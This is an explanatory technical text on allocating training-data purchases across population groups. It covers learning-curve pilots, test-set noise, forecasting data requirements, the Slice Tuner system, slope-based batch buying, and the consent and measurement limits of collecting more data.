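1. Set aside test cases from every group, including groups from which the team may buy no training data.
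2. Choose a few training sizes for each group and combine them, for instance 100, 200 and 400 images from country A with 0, 200 and 400 from country B. This gives nine combinations.
3. Put each country's pilot images in random order and train on nested subsets: the first 100 images, the first 200, then all 400.
4. Shuffle the images and repeat. Five shuffles make 45 models.
5. Fit a curve to each group's results, leaving out sizes at which the model barely beats guessing.
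6. Forecast each group's performance under the allocations the team could afford, with a range for every forecast.

Nested subsets suit a small pilot because the team labels each image once and uses it at several sizes. They also make differences in results between sizes less noisy, since neighbouring subsets share many images. But every shuffle ends with the same 400 images, so repeating the shuffle cannot show how much a different set of pilot images would have changed the largest and most informative measurement.

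Training on different combinations of sizes lets the team separate the effect of a group's own data from the effect of other groups' data. Suppose performance in A depends on n_A + t n_B, and the team always trains on equal numbers from both countries. The effective sample is then (1 + t) n_A. Changing t only rescales this number, and the curve's constants can compensate for that, so every value of t fits equally well. Varying n_B while holding n_A fixed lets the team estimate t.

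Ten countries make 90 ordered pairs, too many to test this way. The distance between a model's internal representations of two groups can serve as a quick first check on which pairs are worth testing.

### Noise in the test results

If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on N test cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / N). With 200 test cases this is about 2.1 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains a team wants to estimate. For instance, Alloula and colleagues measured a 0.4-point effect of sex balance in chest X-rays. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 3,600 test cases from each group.

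Comparing two models on the same test cases measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely, because cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one of the models is right on a fraction d of the N cases, the standard error of the difference is at most √(d/N). With 200 cases and d = 4%, this bound is 1.4 points, compared with a standard error of 3.0 points for two separate test sets.

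A slope effect is a difference between two gains, so measuring it takes four accuracies. If each has an independent standard error of 2.1 points, the slope effect has a standard error of 4.2 points. Even the 7-point slope effect in the invented table near the start would be hard to tell from chance.

Repeated training averages out variation from the choice of training sample, but every model faces the same test cases, so variation from the choice of test set remains. An unusually easy test set raises the whole curve, which distorts the estimated floor more than the slope.

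### A pilot test on book reviews

Rolf and colleagues tried the whole procedure on their book reviews. In each of ten trials, they drew a pilot of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews and trained models on subsets of many sizes and proportions, drawing five subsets for each combination. They fitted their curve, which depends on both the amount of a genre's own data and the amount of pooled data, and chose the allocation with the lowest forecast loss on the worse-off genre. They then drew a fresh training set with that allocation and compared the result with equal and proportional sampling.

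The fitted plan had the lowest average worst-group loss of the three strategies at every size tested, and did not raise the population loss. But the recommended allocation depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. The table gives the recommended share for one of the two genres.

| New training set | Range of recommended shares over ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0002 to 0.04 | 0.01 |
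| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 to 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 40,000 | 0.00002 to 0.82 | 0.07 |

At 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, one pilot led to a plan with about one review from this genre and another led to a plan with about 32,800. In every row, the lowest recommendation is about one review. Rolf and colleagues fitted the curves only to subsets with at least 250 reviews from a genre, so a plan with one review uses the formula far outside the range of the data. A minimum number of samples for each group would rule out such a plan.

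The best share in hindsight also varies erratically, probably because the researchers picked it from about a hundred candidates using only ten trials, so which one came out lowest depended partly on chance.

The plan could still do well on average because a genre's loss depends mainly on the total number of reviews, and quite different shares give similar results. The shares matter more for other groups. When Rolf and colleagues classified animals and vehicles, the population error rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images, so recommending an extreme share would have made the results much worse.

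A team that runs one pilot gets a single recommended share and can't see this spread directly. It can roughly estimate the spread by resampling the pilot examples with replacement and repeating the fit. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the recommended share as one signal among many, especially if the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot or come from a different source.

### From a curve to an amount of data

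When a team uses a fitted curve to estimate how much data it needs to reach a target, small errors in the curve become large errors in the amount of data ordered. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) studied an ImageNet photograph classifier that needs 900,000 training images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to results from up to 600,000 images. The predictions of accuracy at 900,000 images were off by only 1 to 6 points, but the estimates of how many images were needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

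The journal article by Mahmood and colleagues, from the same group at NVIDIA, has a more extreme case. Two curves were each within 6 points of the true accuracy at 900,000 images. The curve that overestimated accuracy implied a requirement of 580,000 images, while the one that underestimated it implied 3 million.

This happens because the curve is flat near the target. If each doubling of the data adds 5 points, a forecast that is 1 point too low raises the estimated data requirement by 15%, and one that is 5 points too low doubles it. Real curves keep flattening, so forecasts that are too low tend to cost more than forecasts that are too high.

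Starting with more data helps a great deal. The table shows the error in forecasting ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points.

| Share of ImageNet used for the fit | Power law | Logarithm | Algebraic root | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.9 | 17.2 | 60.1 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The arctangent did best here, although the power law has more theory behind it. Some formulas nearly always overestimated the data requirement and others nearly always underestimated it, so Lucas and colleagues suggest using all of them to bracket the true requirement. They recommend planning to buy data in up to five rounds and refitting the curves after each one. For formulas that tend to underestimate the requirement, such as the power law, they add a correction learned from earlier tasks.

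Mahmood and colleagues put the uncertainty into the decision itself. They resample the measured points of the curve 500 times and refit, and each refitted curve gives one estimate of the requirement. If the estimates are spread evenly around their average, a team that buys the average amount will fall short half the time. It should instead keep buying until the price c of one more sample equals the penalty P for missing the target, multiplied by the probability that this very sample is the one that reaches it. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the right total is

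μ + σ √(2 ln(P / (cσ√(2π)))).

Suppose the estimated number of samples needed has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000, each sample costs $1, and the penalty for falling short is $50,000. The team should buy enough to have about 14,300 samples, which leaves a 1.6% chance of falling short. If the penalty were below about $5,000, the team should buy nothing and accept falling short.

The experiments covered six image datasets with one, three or five rounds of buying data, for a total of 18 settings. Plain extrapolation from a power law missed more than 30% of the targets in 15 settings. The paper's method missed fewer than 10% in 12 settings, and usually spent at most 50% more than the cheapest possible plan.

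The resampling probably understates the uncertainty, because all the points on the curve come from the same pilot. For data from several sources, Mahmood and colleagues also add up one curve per source. This lets another group's data change the level of a group's curve but not its slope, so it would misjudge the value of the group's own data when the other group's data can replace it.

Dividing a fixed budget among groups is usually easier than forecasting how much data is needed in total. Splits close to the best one perform almost as well, so an estimated curve can be accurate enough to choose the split even when it is too inaccurate to set the total.

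### Slice Tuner

Tae and Whang designed Slice Tuner for teams whose curves are unreliable. It divides a budget among groups, called slices, and refits the curves as the data come in.

For each slice i, the system fits a power law without a floor, b_i n_i^(−a_i), to the loss on 500 validation cases. Larger subsets get more weight in the fit, and the final curve is an average of five. The system then looks for the purchases d_i that minimise

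Σ_i L_i + λ Σ_i max(0, L_i / A − 1), with L_i = b_i (n_i + d_i)^(−a_i),

while spending exactly the budget. L_i is the forecast loss on slice i and A is the current average loss. The second sum adds a penalty for each slice that does worse than A, and λ sets its weight. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optimum in which a search could get stuck, so standard software solves it quickly.

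This penalty never makes an allocation score worse for lowering the loss on a slice, as a penalty on every distance from the mean could. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in ten classes, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss from 0.160 to 0.112, but raised the overall loss from 0.284 to 0.317. At λ = 10, the system bought no data for five of the ten classes.

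Fitting a separate curve for each of ten slices, with ten subsets per curve and five rounds of refitting, takes 500 training runs. Tae and Whang cut this to 50 by shrinking all the slices together and measuring every slice's loss on the same model. In their tests this was about 11 times faster and gave similar results. But because all the slices grow together, the curves can't separate the effect of a slice's own data from the effect of other slices' data. Tae and Whang acknowledge that the method assumes the slices are independent, and they rely on frequent refitting to correct the errors.

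They measured one such dependence with UTKFace, a collection of face photographs they divided into eight slices by gender and four racial categories. They added photographs only of white men and kept the other slices at 300 photographs each. (The starting number for white men is 50 in the paper's text but 300 in a caption.) The loss fell for white women and rose for most of the other slices, and these changes grew as the slices became more unequal in size.

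The model's task was to classify people's race, which probably explains much of this. White men and white women share a label, so adding white men makes the model more likely to predict "white", which helps with white women and hurts with everyone else. In the face-matching experiments of Hong and colleagues, where race didn't help predict the answer, adding data from any group helped every other group. A team that sees harm like that seen in UTKFace should first check whether the purchase changed the mix of labels. If it did, reweighting the labels might remove the harm without discarding the new data.

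If a planned purchase would change the ratio of the largest slice to the smallest by more than a set limit, Slice Tuner buys only part of the data and refits the curves. Tae and Whang illustrate this with two slices of 5 and 10 samples, a budget of 55, a price of 1 per sample, a minimum slice size of 10 and a limit of 1 on the change in the ratio.

1. The system buys 5 samples for the first slice to reach the minimum. Both slices now have 10, the ratio is 1, and 50 of the budget is left.
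2. The optimisation proposes 10 more samples for the first slice and 40 for the second. That would make the sizes 20 and 50 and the ratio 2.5, a change of 1.5.
3. The system scales the purchase down by a factor x so that the ratio reaches only 2. Solving (10 + 40x) / (10 + 10x) = 2 gives x = 0.5.
4. It buys 5 and 20 samples. The slices now have 15 and 30, and 25 of the budget is left.
5. It refits the curves and plans again.

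In the version Tae and Whang mostly used, the limit rises by 1 each round. The second plan can then spend the remaining 25 freely, because even putting all of it into the larger slice would change the ratio by only 1.7.

The ratio is a crude signal because it ignores how similar the slices are and does not change when all slices grow in proportion, even if one is close to its loss floor. Refitting was still clearly better than planning once. On a mix of clothing and digit images, planning once led to buying too much data for some slices, and the largest gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss rose from 0.69 to 1.17. With refitting, that gap fell to 0.40.

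Tae and Whang compared the system with two simple rules: buying the same amount of data for every slice, and topping up the smallest slices until all are equal. In the table, all slices start at the same size, so the two rules give the same allocation. The budget was 3,000, or 300 for the census data.

| Dataset | Loss before buying | Loss, equal purchases | Loss, Slice Tuner | Average gap, equal purchases | Average gap, Slice Tuner |
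|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Clothing and digits | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census income | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

Slice Tuner reduced the gaps between groups more than it reduced the loss. For faces, its advantage in loss was 0.007, not much larger than the reported margins of 0.004 and 0.005. On the mixed clothing and digit images, however, the simple rules needed 15% to 100% more budget to reach the same loss. Slice Tuner also beat them on the clothing images when each class began with only 30 images and the curves were very noisy. Apparently, a rough estimate of which curves are steep is enough to improve on buying equal amounts for every group. But the simple rules are weak baselines because neither uses performance, and the comparison did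 not include worst-group-first sampling.

### Slopes from recent purchases

A team that buys data in batches doesn't need a full curve, because the greedy rule uses only the gain from the next batch. In the simulation of genetic risk scores, Cai and colleagues estimated this gain by fitting a line to each group's last five measurements. To allow for noise, they drew a slope at random from a normal distribution centred on the fitted slope, with the slope's standard error as its standard deviation, cut off at zero. Draws vary more when a group's slope is uncertain, so such a group still sometimes gets the next batch, and the new measurement reduces the uncertainty.

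The estimated slope depends heavily on how many measurements the line is fitted to. Suppose error above the floor falls as 1/√n and the team has measured it every 100 samples up to 1,000. A straight line through the last five points is about 45% steeper than the curve at 1,000. Fitting all ten points cuts the noise in the slope to about a third, but makes the line nearly four times as steep as the curve there. If every group's slope is too steep by the same factor, the ranking of the groups doesn't change. But a group with older measurements or a more sharply bending curve would be allocated too much data.

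With a shared model, the team has to regress each group's performance on the amounts of data from all groups. It can separate the groups' effects only if the proportions of data it bought from them have varied between purchases. Cai and colleagues say that a team could instead resample its data and train several models at each size if training takes little compute, but their own models took too much compute for that.

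### Test data for groups without training data

A plan that buys no training data from some groups, as in the four-country example, relies on estimated transfer weights, which the team has to check with test cases from those groups. For groups with training data, a team that is short of test cases can use cross-validation, but for the others, test cases are the only evidence of how well the model works. Even 200 test cases can expose a serious mistake. If the team expects 85% accuracy and the model gets 75%, the difference is about four standard errors.

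The precision of a group's result depends on how many test cases come from that group, whatever its share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population therefore needs about as many test cases as one that makes up 99% for an equally precise result. A test set that mirrors the population will usually have too few cases from the groups the team knows least about.

### What a sample count leaves out

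Collecting more data from a poorly served group can help. Rolf and colleagues mention companies that gathered more faces after the Gender Shades audit exposed their systems' errors, and often raised overall accuracy too. But Rolf and colleagues also call it naive to assume that a team can easily and ethically collect more data about any group, and they cite Paullada and colleagues on collection that burdens people with surveillance or bypasses their consent.

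The allocation formulas can make this burden worse. In the earlier example of groups that make up 99% and 1% of the population, the allocation with the lowest population error took 9.1% of its data from the small group, so each member of that group would be about ten times as likely to end up in the dataset as a member of the large one. A team can include some of the burden in its budget, which Cai and colleagues note may cover time and effort as well as money. Consent is better treated as a cap on n_g, because no marginal return makes up for its absence. Cai and colleagues also note that a team may have no responsible way to collect more of some kinds of data, such as records of people's dealings with the police, and suggest synthetic data or a different model in such cases.

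The UTKFace purchases show how easily data buyers can overlook consent. Tae and Whang paid online workers 4 cents for each photograph of a person from a requested group, taken from any website. Photographs of Indian women took the longest to find, so the system priced them at 1.5 times those of Black men. The price reflects only the worker's time, and people whose pictures are on a public website have not thereby agreed to help train a classifier that guesses race.

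Some of the photographs also showed people from the wrong group, and the researchers removed the obvious errors by hand. Any remaining errors affect both the value of the training data and the measured accuracy. Suppose 20% of the images labelled as group A really come from group B, and an image from B is worth 0.3 of an image from A for training. Buying 100 images labelled A then adds the equivalent of 86 images from A. If the test data has the same error rate and the model's accuracy is 70% on A and 90% on B, the team will measure 74% on A and underestimate the gap.

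Poor measurement is a deeper problem because no learning curve can reveal it. Suppose a city wants to predict where crimes will happen and uses arrests as labels. More records from a heavily policed district will improve arrest forecasts there, and the measured error will fall as the formulas predict. But the test labels are arrests too, so the curve would look the same even if the model were learning only where the police patrol. Rolf and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach for the view that collecting data more thoroughly is unlikely to solve such problems. The city would have to find a better measure of crime before restarting the pilot.
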